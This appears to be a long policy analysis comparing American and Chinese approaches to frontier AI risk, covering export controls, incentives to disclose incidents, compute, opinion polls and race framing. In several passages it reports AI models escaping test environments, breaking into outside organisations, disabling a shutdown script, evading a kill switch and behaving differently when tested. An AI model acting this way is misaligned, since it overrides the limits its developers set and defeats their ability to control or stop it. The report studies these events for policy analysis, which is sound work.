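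The controls could improve safety by encouraging developers to keep their most dangerous models on servers they control, where foreign customers could still use them. But safety may not be the main purpose. The ministry said it wanted to prevent "losing control over technologies", according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). This appears to mean losing control over who has a technology, rather than losing control of an AI system. When the press first reported possible restrictions, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether they reflected worry about AI's behaviour or about leaking know-how.

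Chinese regulators had tolerated open releases until then. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They may judge a much stronger model differently. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that frontier open-source technology face a security assessment and that the most sensitive technology generally stay closed.

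### Who rewards and punishes developers

Developers in the two countries depend on different people, and only some of those people care much about frontier risk.

| Group | Influence on American developers | Influence on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Pay for capability and reliability; may leave if a model refuses legitimate work | Pay little at home for text services; value low prices and being able to run a model themselves |
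| Investors | Want growth, but could lose heavily after a disaster | Include governments, whose stake can put off foreign customers |
| Regulators | Can restrict a model on security grounds or fine a company | Can block or suspend a service at home and may soon license some exports |
| Foreign buyers | Buy hosted services; European regulators can punish failures | Often distrust services run from China but may accept open weights |
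| Recruits | Can choose between employers and sometimes resign publicly over safety | Have few dedicated frontier-safety teams to choose from |

Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and derives its value from its reputation as a national champion and the expectation of state support. Such a company can afford to give its models away, and it probably has more to fear from embarrassing the government than from disappointing a customer.

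A Chinese company can't fully repair its reputation abroad by improving safety, because some buyers object to its nationality. In October 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, as ChinaTechNews reported. A better system card would help reassure a foreign bank worried about security flaws, but it would not lift a ban like that.

Safety staff are among the harder audiences for American developers to satisfy. They are scarce and can judge a company's work from the inside, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic showed how much attention one of them can attract. ByteDance's decision to recruit in California suggests that Chinese companies now want to compete for the same people.

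### Does a reputation for safety pay?

Anthropic has the best safety scores of any developer and has been very successful, but its success may have little to do with its safety scores. Claude also led Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, so a company that bought access may have wanted the best coding model available and never looked at the system card. Total sales don't show whether customers chose Claude for its safety or its performance.

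Anthropic provides a more useful test, because its reputation for safety suffered while its products did not. In February 2026 the company dropped its best-known safety promise, which was to pause training. Its critic Karpf pointed out that by September it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Breaking the promise evidently did not ruin its business, though it may have lost some customers or staff whom nobody has counted.

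Buyers elsewhere in the market don't seem to put safety first. Hall cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many companies' models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Mozilla measured use by the amount of text processed, which favours cheap models. The figures also exclude big companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, many users chose models that had done worse in published safety tests.

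Share-offering documents are also limited evidence. American law requires companies selling shares to disclose significant risks to investors, who can sue over misleading statements. A warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its models could cause a catastrophe would therefore be partly legal protection, and a passage about customers' trust in its safety work would be partly a sales pitch. Better evidence would be contracts that Anthropic won or lost on safety grounds, or customers who paid more for a safer but equally capable model.

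Customers have reason to pay for some kinds of safety. A business that lets an agent manage its email has good reason to choose one that ignores instructions planted by attackers, because the business would bear the loss. ByteDance's Seed made this case in its recruitment notice, calling safety a core capability that decides whether companies can use models on a large scale. A customer has much less reason to pay for protection against a biological weapon, since the victims would mostly be other people. Developers can therefore profit from making models reliable, while reducing the largest risks may depend on conscience and law.

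### Are the warnings marketing?

Sceptics in both countries suspect that developers warn about their models to advertise them. The suspicion has some basis, because the same result can be used both to warn people about a model and to promote it. Z.ai's model card treats GLM-5.3's hacking skills as a reason for caution, while 吕's article in the business press calls them a highlight of the launch.

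Warnings about AI risk can also hurt a developer's competitors. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape", according to Scientific American. OpenAI sells access to closed models and would gain if governments restricted open ones. Ball may well believe what he wrote, but OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

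However, developers also disclose their own mistakes, which they would not do if their warnings were only marketing. OpenAI disclosed that it had not used its monitoring tools during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and later disclosed that its kill switch had failed. Neither admission makes customers more likely to trust the company with confidential files. Some warnings also proved accurate when UK AISI and CAISI, government bodies with nothing to sell, measured the hacking ability of several models.

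A company can exaggerate a danger for publicity, but it can also get publicity by warning of a real one, so a publicity motive doesn't show that a warning is false. Delays and restrictions that hurt a company's business are better evidence than the wording of a launch announcement. By that measure, Moonshot's deliberate reduction of its model's test score is hard to explain as advertising for the model's hacking skills, although it may be good publicity for the company.

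### The cost of candour

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a similar incident at Anthropic both happened in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that one of its recent models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies published documents about what had happened. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the European Commission's AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

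In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, wrote that a decision could come that month or slip into January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers.

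The companies may never pay a fine. Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. But even an investigation that ends without a fine takes up staff time and produces bad headlines.

OpenAI would probably not have been better off staying silent. Hugging Face was already investigating the attack, so the break-in might have become public anyway, and OpenAI would have looked far worse if it had been caught hiding it. For Anthropic, this depended on whether the three organisations had noticed the access and could trace it. A company that stayed silent might also have broken California's SB 53, although it could have filed the incident report that the law requires without telling the public.

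MiniMax was freer to choose whether to disclose what had happened. M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure, so no outside victim could have complained, and no Chinese rule required MiniMax to publish the incident. It would very likely have faced no consequences for staying silent.

Companies can have a financial incentive to hide incidents that are unlikely to be discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects an incident to cost €100 million if it discloses it, and €400 million if it hides it and is found out. Hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 25%. The chance may well be that low for an incident inside the company's own network, but probably isn't for an attack on a well-known technology company. Companies therefore have most reason to disclose the most visible incidents, and the hidden ones may include near misses from which other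 developers could learn.

The Commission can fairly answer that it is looking into break-ins at other organisations and would have done so however it had learned of them. If a public confession ended the matter, a developer could be careless and avoid punishment by apologising. But regulators can punish the conduct while showing some leniency to companies that report it. European competition authorities already reduce or cancel fines for companies that reveal their own cartels. The AI Office could do something similar, and it could also make discovery more likely by requiring outside evaluators. Without such measures, developers in Hangzhou or San Francisco may conclude that the two companies were investigated because they spoke up.

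### Do chip controls leave less for safety tests?

Some of Graylin's contacts blamed American chip limits for weaker safety testing. They added that the United States would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power if safety were really its priority.

Chinese developers do face a shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. They also report that America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals together invested less than $40 billion. Visitors to China wrote in Lawfare that almost every AI researcher they met complained of the shortage.

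The arithmetic also supports this argument. A thorough set of tests uses about as much computing power for a small developer as for a large one, if their models are similar. If the tests took 0.1% of an American developer's yearly computing power, they would take 2% of the yearly total for a Chinese developer with a twentieth as much. A company that considered the tests important could still spare that much.

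Developers have published very little about what their tests cost. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes 20% extra computing power, but that figure covers continuous supervision during training and testing, so it is a poor guide to the cost of an evaluation before release. Long hacking exercises, in which an agent works for hours and evaluators repeat each attempt many times, must be among the more expensive tests. Asking a chatbot a few thousand dangerous questions is cheap compared with serving millions of users.

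Chinese developers already run some demanding tests. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on three hacking benchmarks and published the scores beside those of its American competitors. Moonshot was able to compare its restricted model with a similar unrestricted one. Both companies found the computing power when the results were useful to them. A chip shortage could explain why a developer runs a test five times instead of fifty, but not why it doesn't publish the results it has, name its thresholds or protect staff who report problems.

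Developers with more chips might not use them for safety. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company put substantially more computing power into the later stages of training than it had for Kimi K3, and used it to improve the model in hundreds of areas. xAI faces no American export controls on its chips, yet it scored below Z.ai and Alibaba in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. A laboratory can use spare computing power to test more or to train a more dangerous model sooner, and its customers and investors will usually prefer the second.

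The Chinese laboratories would have a stronger case if they asked for computing time reserved for safety tests rather than chips they could use for anything. American or international evaluators could provide that time, with the results open to both sides. Graylin found unprompted support in Shanghai for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the IAEA's role in nuclear energy, and a shared testing facility would fit that idea. It would also show how much of the problem was due to a lack of computing power.

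## How do the American and Chinese public debates about AI risk differ, and why?

Worried voters and customers can push developers towards caution, and American developers face far more of them than Chinese developers do. Chinese officials and scientists discuss some of the same dangers as Americans, but usually without arguing about them in public. This leaves two differences to explain: what ordinary people think about AI risk, and what people argue about openly.

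### Opinion polls

For its *Flash Poll* (2025), the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. Edelman counted people as trusting AI if they chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale. The polling company Ipsos had surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries that spring. The last two rows of the table come from Ipsos, as reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and *China's Last Bus*, Zilan Qian's Asterisk essay on Chinese attitudes to AI. The other rows come from Edelman.

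| Respondents who... | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| embrace its growing use | 54% | 17% |
| reject its growing use | 10% | 49% |
| trust scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI | 87% | 53% |
| trust chief executives to tell the truth about it | 83% | 27% |
| think business leaders are not fully honest about job cuts | 39% | 70% |
| see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products | over 85% | under 45% |
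| trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly | no figure | 31% |

In the Ipsos survey, Americans had the least trust in their own government to regulate AI. But when the Pew Research Center asked in the same spring whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI "effectively", 44% of Americans said they did, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey. The two polls differed in sample and wording, but if results for one country can vary this much between surveys, small gaps between countries mean little.

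The missing Chinese figure matters because confidence in the state is one of the main explanations for why the Chinese public is calm about AI. Edelman doesn't provide a substitute, since it didn't ask people in China whether government leaders tell the truth about AI.

Some Chinese respondents were worried about AI. In the poorest quarter of Edelman's Chinese sample, 36% expected generative AI to leave people like them behind, compared with 21% in the richest quarter. The American figures were 65% and 47%, so rich Americans were more likely to expect this than poor Chinese people. Ipsos found that China was among the countries most excited about AI products, and fewer than half of Chinese respondents were nervous about them.

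The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024 found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. The students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. They still strongly supported regulation. Students at China's two most prestigious universities are not typical of the public, and they answered before the escapes and break-ins of 2026.

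A newer survey suggests that people in both countries want humans to stay in charge of at least some decisions. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country, respondents were least willing to accept a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

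### Samples, caution and translation

All these polls probably overstate how familiar and comfortable the Chinese population is with AI. Edelman and Jungherr's team both surveyed people online, which leaves out those who rarely use the internet. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, because online samples in emerging economies include too many young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, so sampling is less likely to explain the whole gap, but these controls can't correct for the absence of people who never joined an online panel.

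Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Questions about behaviour are less sensitive, and the two countries' answers still differ. In Edelman's survey, 60% of Chinese employees said they used AI at work at least weekly, compared with 37% of Americans. People can use a tool they dislike, especially if their employer expects it, but given these answers, caution towards pollsters is unlikely to fully explain Chinese acceptance of AI.

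A bigger problem is that "trust" can mean different things. Qian points out that a respondent might trust the technology, a chatbot's answers, or that AI will bring opportunities too important to miss. Edelman's own figures support her point. 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI but only 54% embraced its growing use, so at least 33% must have trusted it without embracing its growing use.

Translation can also change the answers. Jungherr's team wrote its questionnaire in German, had it translated into English, and based the other versions, including the Chinese one, on the English text. The German version states that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat to humanity, while the English says that unchecked development *could* pose such threats. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can agree with the English sentence but not the German one.

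The averages suggest that such differences in wording matter. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with the existential-threat statement was 5.6 among British respondents and 5.0 among Germans. The German statement about job losses was also stronger than the English one, and the British average for it was 0.9 points higher. On two other statements about risk, where the wording matched closely, the gap was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Germans may have other reasons for answering as they did, but translation could easily distort a poll comparing American and Chinese fears of extinction in the same way.

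### The debates of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped make warnings of catastrophe major American news. Mrinank Sharma had resigned from a leading laboratory in February, warning that the world was in peril. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind between July and September, saying they were concerned about the harm frontier models could do. Members of Congress then called for emergency shutdown mechanisms, rules for frontier models or a pause in work on superintelligence. Chen traced the argument for Chinese readers in his Huxiu article.

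Chen used a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, hosted by Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, to show how the Americans disagreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put forward the three steps from his essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to the idea that a company should slow down only if others do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, treated safety as an engineering problem. In his view, a company should fix a faulty product before releasing it, but otherwise the industry should move as fast as it can.

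Altman's position was stricter than OpenAI's own framework, which makes some allowance for what rivals do. Chen thought the disagreement was mainly about money. Strict rules could constrain Anthropic and OpenAI but also help them keep out newcomers, while Nvidia would lose sales if the industry slowed.

Chen asked why the danger of losing control of AI had become a public conflict in the United States, while China had handled it through administrative procedures. He noted that by the end of 2025, Chinese regulators had filed 748 generative AI services and registered another 435 applications or functions. He also described how the rules for companion chatbots turn the idea of human control into product requirements, such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine and limiting addictive use.

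Product rules like these do little about the danger that worried Coxon, so Chen's comparison is better at explaining how China handles everyday harms than why so few Chinese developers publicly discuss extreme ones. Chen also criticized the American system, where everyone can define the risk but perhaps nobody is held responsible for the outcome.

Reporting from Beijing for The New York Times, Lily Kuo wrote in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that China could simply switch off a rogue AI, black out the internet and round up the people responsible. Some in China also saw warnings about AI risk as an attempt to hold their country back, and Thorbecke noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) that Beijing dismissed some of them as "fearmongering".

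The contrast was already apparent six months earlier, when The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) described optimism among Chinese policymakers and the public. Journalists also portrayed China differently in September. The headline of the New Zealand newspaper Otago Daily Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) suggested concern, while Kuo's suggested scepticism. Both can be accurate, because a government can doubt that a disaster is near and still prepare for one.

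Private conversation seems to differ as well. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their "p(doom)", or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said no and wondered whether Americans really did that. He also said people did not read *AI 2027*, a widely discussed American scenario of rapid AI progress, because it was "too political". Labenz did not name his contacts, and Anthropic sponsored the episode, but the professor's surprise fits the other accounts.

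### Safety against speed, or control against speed?

One reading is that Americans weigh safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh speed against control, meaning the state's power to decide how people use AI and what it does to society. On this reading, a Chinese official would welcome a powerful new model as long as the government could control it, whereas Amodei would want to slow down even if his own government firmly controlled the company.

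An essay by Chen Yixin, the state security minister, is good evidence for this. It appeared on 13 September, during the American argument about extinction. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister described six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Two days later, in the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke wrote that Beijing's fear of people using AI to tear society apart was more immediate than its fear of rogue agents.

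The minister's priorities partly reflect his job, since his ministry exists to protect the regime. A health or science minister might have written a different list. The Chinese regulators' actions in 2023 are stronger evidence. According to Labenz, they did not allow companies to launch chatbots comparable to ChatGPT for about six months while officials wrote the standards. China thus gave up some speed in a race it cared about, and the resulting rules put political content first.

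President Xi Jinping's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 fits this reading less well. Xi discussed how people should live alongside machines that think, and said that safeguards against loss of control had to improve faster. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "keep AI under human control". Labenz, who quoted the speech from a translation by Matt Sheehan, thought it made Xi sound more worried about AI safety than any prominent American politician.

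Xi's phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous. It could be read cynically as the party losing control of society, a reading Labenz considers incomplete rather than wrong. China's commerce ministry used similar words in October about technologies leaking abroad. Chinese officials may also want to control other things, but the examples in TC260's September framework, such as a model disabling a shutdown script, are failures of human control over a machine.

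Chinese scientists have published a growing number of papers on the same failures. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in Concordia AI's database rose from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. Labenz estimated that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* appeared in December 2024, and another Chinese paper, from 2025, examines models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in 2024 that capability and safety should rise together, like a 45-degree line on a graph.

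Zhou's image shows how a Chinese scientist can take the danger seriously without proposing a pause. If safety falls below the line, a developer can either slow down or improve safety faster, and Chinese officials clearly prefer the second. Business Report's *The US and China diverge on how best to manage AI's growing risks*, which summarises a *New York Times* article, also describes Chinese research moving from controlling content towards examining what AI systems can do. But a count of papers does not show whether developers act on them, and a Chinese state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority.

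The control-versus-speed reading therefore describes the priorities of Chinese security officials and content regulators better than Chinese thinking in general. It also oversimplifies the American side. Many Americans worry more about jobs, deepfakes, companion chatbots or the environmental cost of data centres than about a race to superintelligence. The US government also showed an interest in control when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

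### Why is the Chinese debate quieter?

**Confidence in state control.** People who believe their government can stop a dangerous AI have less reason to campaign against one. In *NYT*, a Russian state outlet's summary of Kuo's report, Мамаев (2026) adds that China's authorities showed during the pandemic that they could lock down cities and manage hundreds of millions of people. Labenz heard a version of this argument about open weights, that Chinese officials may see a release as reversible within China because they can press cloud companies to remove a model and could probably find an unregistered data centre by its electricity use.

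This confidence depends on someone noticing the problem in time for the government to switch the system off. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover what their escaped model had done. A blackout in China also wouldn't stop copies of a model running in other countries. The belief could still explain why people are calm, even if it is partly mistaken.

International polls give this explanation some support. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 73% in Malaysia trusted their governments to regulate AI, and people in these countries were also among the most optimistic about AI. Japan is an exception, because only 32% of respondents there trusted their government on AI, almost as few as in the United States, yet according to Stanford HAI most people in Japan expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

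Many Chinese people have seen technology improve their lives within a few decades. China had no high-speed railways in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of them by 2025, and shoppers went straight from cash to mobile payments. Qian accepts that this produced real enthusiasm for technology but thinks the account is incomplete. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million workers had lost their jobs in state companies because of reforms. In the Tiexi district of Shenyang, an old industrial centre in the northeast, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs.

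Qian argues that people learned from this period that nobody could stop economic change and that anyone who failed to adapt would be left behind. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this the "last bus" mentality. This mentality would explain why more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses in 2023, and why crowds queued in 2026 to have engineers install the agent OpenClaw on their phones, despite official warnings about its security. In one survey Qian cites, 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI, although 49% believed it would replace jobs.

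In Edelman's survey, trust in AI was 88% among Chinese respondents aged 18 to 34 and 86% in both older groups, which fits neither explanation especially well. If memories of rapid growth made people trust AI, older respondents should trust it more than younger ones, who face an unemployment rate of nearly 17%, and if memories of the layoffs made people wary, they should trust it less. But parents may have passed on what they learned, and an online survey probably misses many of the workers who lost most in the 1990s.

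According to the Straits Times' summary of Kuo's article, Chinese culture treats AI as part of nature, in contrast to apocalyptic Western views. This claim is hard to test because almost any attitude common in China can be called cultural after the fact. Labenz found little sign that philosophical tradition guides Chinese researchers. When he asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian thought, a professor replied that his generation were engineers who had hardly studied philosophy.

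Culture also changes too slowly to explain recent changes in opinion. According to Edelman, trust in AI rose by nine percentage points in China and ten in Britain between November 2023 and October 2025. Old traditions might explain why Chinese trust was already high, but Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand are also optimistic about AI and have quite different religious and philosophical traditions.

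Chinese censors evidently allow discussion of losing control of AI. Xi raised the subject, Huxiu described Coxon's warning in detail, and Concordia AI publishes its risk scores for Chinese models in Chinese. But censorship can still prevent conflict, since academics can discuss a danger and avoid accusing a company or the government.

The absence of independent organisations also keeps public debate in China quieter. Labenz credits much of Western AI safety research to small nonprofits, where a few people with an unpopular idea could work on it for years if they found one rich donor. In China the same research takes place mostly in universities, where professors have less freedom to start a public dispute because their careers depend on their institutions. Some of the quiet could therefore remain even if censorship ended.

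Censorship also affects which explanations Chinese writers can offer for the quiet. A commercial site could much more easily publish an article attributing it to China's position in the industry than one attributing it to fear of the censors, so how often each explanation appears is weak evidence of which is right.

Li Yong, the researcher Chen interviewed, pointed out that Chinese developers are still catching up to the frontier. The timing of several changes fits this. Chinese research on dangerous capabilities expanded as the models improved, and MiniMax described an escape once it had a model capable of one.

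China's distance from the frontier may help explain the silence of Chinese engineers, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why the Chinese public is so positive about AI. Germany is further from the frontier than China, yet only 39% of Germans trusted AI in Edelman's survey, and many more rejected its growing use than embraced it. Ordinary people probably don't follow which country leads a benchmark.

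### How to tell the explanations apart

The five explanations overlap, so comparing optimistic countries doesn't show which are right. Singapore's optimism, for example, fits three of them, because the country has grown rich quickly, people trust its powerful government on AI, and most of its citizens are ethnically Chinese. Better tests would use cases in which the explanations predict different results.

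| Explanation | Taiwan's public compared with China's | Chinese answers when nobody can trace them | Chinese concern as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the state | More worried, if it trusts its government less | Similar | Stays low while the state seems in control |
| Experience of growth | Similar, since Taiwan also grew quickly | Similar | Depends on who gains and who loses work |
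| Cultural attitudes | Similar | Similar | Changes slowly |
| Censorship | More worried | More worried | Rises in private more than in public |
| Distance from the frontier | Similar or calmer | Similar | Rises, first among specialists |

Jungherr's team has asked the same survey questions in Taiwan and China, using traditional and simplified Chinese characters respectively. If answers about losing control and existential threats were similar in the two places, culture or growth would look more plausible as an explanation. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because Taiwan's free press, its competitive elections and the military threat it faces from China could each affect how people feel about powerful technology.

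A list experiment could measure how much Chinese respondents understate their concerns about AI. Researchers would give half of the sample three harmless statements and ask only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "The government could not stop a dangerous AI." If, to use invented numbers, the first group agreed with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.0, then about 40% of people would agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody would have revealed an individual opinion. If only 15% agreed when asked directly, caution would explain much of the apparent lack of concern.

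The same method could supply the missing figure on trust in the government. Researchers could then check whether Chinese people who trust the state more also worry less about AI, as the first explanation predicts. They could test Qian's argument by asking separately whether respondents enjoy using AI, expect to benefit from it, and feel they have any choice. Comparing the northeast with the southern coast, where the reforms of the 1990s brought rapid growth, would show whether local experience still matters.

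Press coverage needs a separate test, because the articles by Chen, Kuo and Thorbecke are examples chosen by their writers and editors. In a content analysis, researchers could collect every article on AI risk from selected American and Chinese outlets in the same weeks, and have several coders record the danger stressed, the party blamed and the remedy proposed in each. They could also compare state newspapers with commercial sites, and saved copies with what remained online a month later, to help distinguish what editors chose to ignore from what censors removed.

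MiniMax's disclosure that M4 had escaped its test environment is a chance to test this. A Chinese company has now reported the kind of incident that alarmed Americans in the summer, so distance from the frontier is a weaker reason for silence than it was in September. If Chinese journalists and researchers begin to argue openly about whether MiniMax was careful enough, Li's explanation will look stronger. If specialists discuss the escape privately while the press treats it as a technical achievement, censorship or confidence in the state will look like a more likely explanation.

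## How is rivalry between the two countries used in arguments about AI risk?

Race framing presents AI development as a contest between nations in which slowing down means losing. American politicians use it when they call regulation a gift to Beijing, and Chinese commentators use it when they call American safety warnings a plot to hold China back. Some people use the rivalry to argue for caution, so readers cannot infer which policy a speaker wants from a mention of China alone.

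### The frame and its early critics

In 2017 China adopted a national plan for AI, and Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A year later, two researchers at Cambridge, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, criticised the framing of AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making governments less willing to cooperate. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety, whoever won. The winner might also use its power badly. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted leaders to present AI as a shared project instead.

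Talk of winning an AI race is a concern because a government that announces it must win gives its rival a reason to speed up. The rival's response then seems to prove that the race was already real.

American policy has mostly moved towards the race frame since then. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. President Trump's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*.

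### The argument in steps

The American version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. China will keep developing more powerful AI whatever the United States does.
2. The country that gets the most powerful AI first will gain a decisive advantage.
3. If the United States slows down, China will get there first.
4. Restraint is therefore more dangerous for Americans than speed.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the winner will control what it has built. If an American system escapes its developer's control, the United States may gain nothing from building it before China did.

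### Is China's government pursuing AGI?

Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and are not aiming for AGI. He cited the 2017 plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative as evidence. He described China as running several races at once, to make models cheaper, get more people to use them and build them into robots, cars and other machines.

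Planned spending fits this account. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan argued that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

But low spending could also mean that China cannot afford to race. Chan himself attributed China's approach partly to its shortage of chips and capital, and the government might change its goals once Chinese developers have more of both. He also compared China's effort to build its own chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023.

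Others think China is already pursuing AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that proposed the American programme, told Reuters in 2024 that China was racing towards it. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in 2025 that Western observers were looking in the wrong place. They studied a project in Wuhan, where AI systems learn from real factories and public services, and described it as an alternative route to AGI. On this view, the practical projects that Chan cites could be part of an effort to build AGI. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that China's latest Five-Year Plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. That ranking shows that AI is a high priority, but it does not establish that China's goal is AGI.

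Chinese companies may have different goals from their government. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and a company doesn't need a national AGI programme to build a dangerous model. The claim that China will not stop is therefore better supported than the claim that its government is racing to AGI. Chinese developers will probably keep improving their models under present conditions, but it is much less certain that they would do so under an agreement that also bound their American competitors.

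### Would the leader gain a decisive advantage?

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't give a country military domination by itself. The country also needs factories, energy, engineers, allies and a way to put the model to use, and China is strong in several of these. Chan told Congress that the Chinese company Unitree said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that American robotics firms may struggle to produce on the same scale.

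A lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader could use it before the other side caught up, or if the lead grew, which could happen if AI speeds up its own development. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this had started to happen across the industry, which makes the race argument more plausible than it was in 2018. But he also thinks this process could outpace people's ability to control AI, which makes winning more dangerous. Bauschard points to this conflict by asking why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overwhelm every other kind of strength.

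Remler objects to the race frame for a different reason, although he regards China as a threat. He argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself would endanger Americans even if an American system were better. Rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He would rather measure what Chinese models can do.

### How much restraint can a leader afford?

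If both countries are improving their models at the same speed and only American developers slow down, the time they can gain for safety work before losing their lead equals the lead itself. Suppose that Chinese developers are eight months behind, as CAISI estimated in 2026. If the Americans halved their speed, the Chinese would catch up in 16 months. The Americans would make eight months' worth of progress in that time, which leaves eight extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the Chinese would catch up in eight months, and the Americans would again have gained eight.

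Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Under these assumptions, American developers could not gain that time alone and still stay ahead. They would need a bigger lead or Chinese participation, and Amodei has asked for both.

The calculation leaves out how the two countries' speeds affect each other. Some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of stronger American models, a technique called distillation. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them and might slow down too, though Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their progress. Chan also says that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short term but pushed China to build its own chips sooner.

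Many safety measures also delay a developer far less than a general slowdown would. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait after training a model takes up about 6% of an eight-month lead, although such waits add up if a company releases many models. Publishing test results takes almost no time. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak objection to testing, reporting or outside inspection.

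### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

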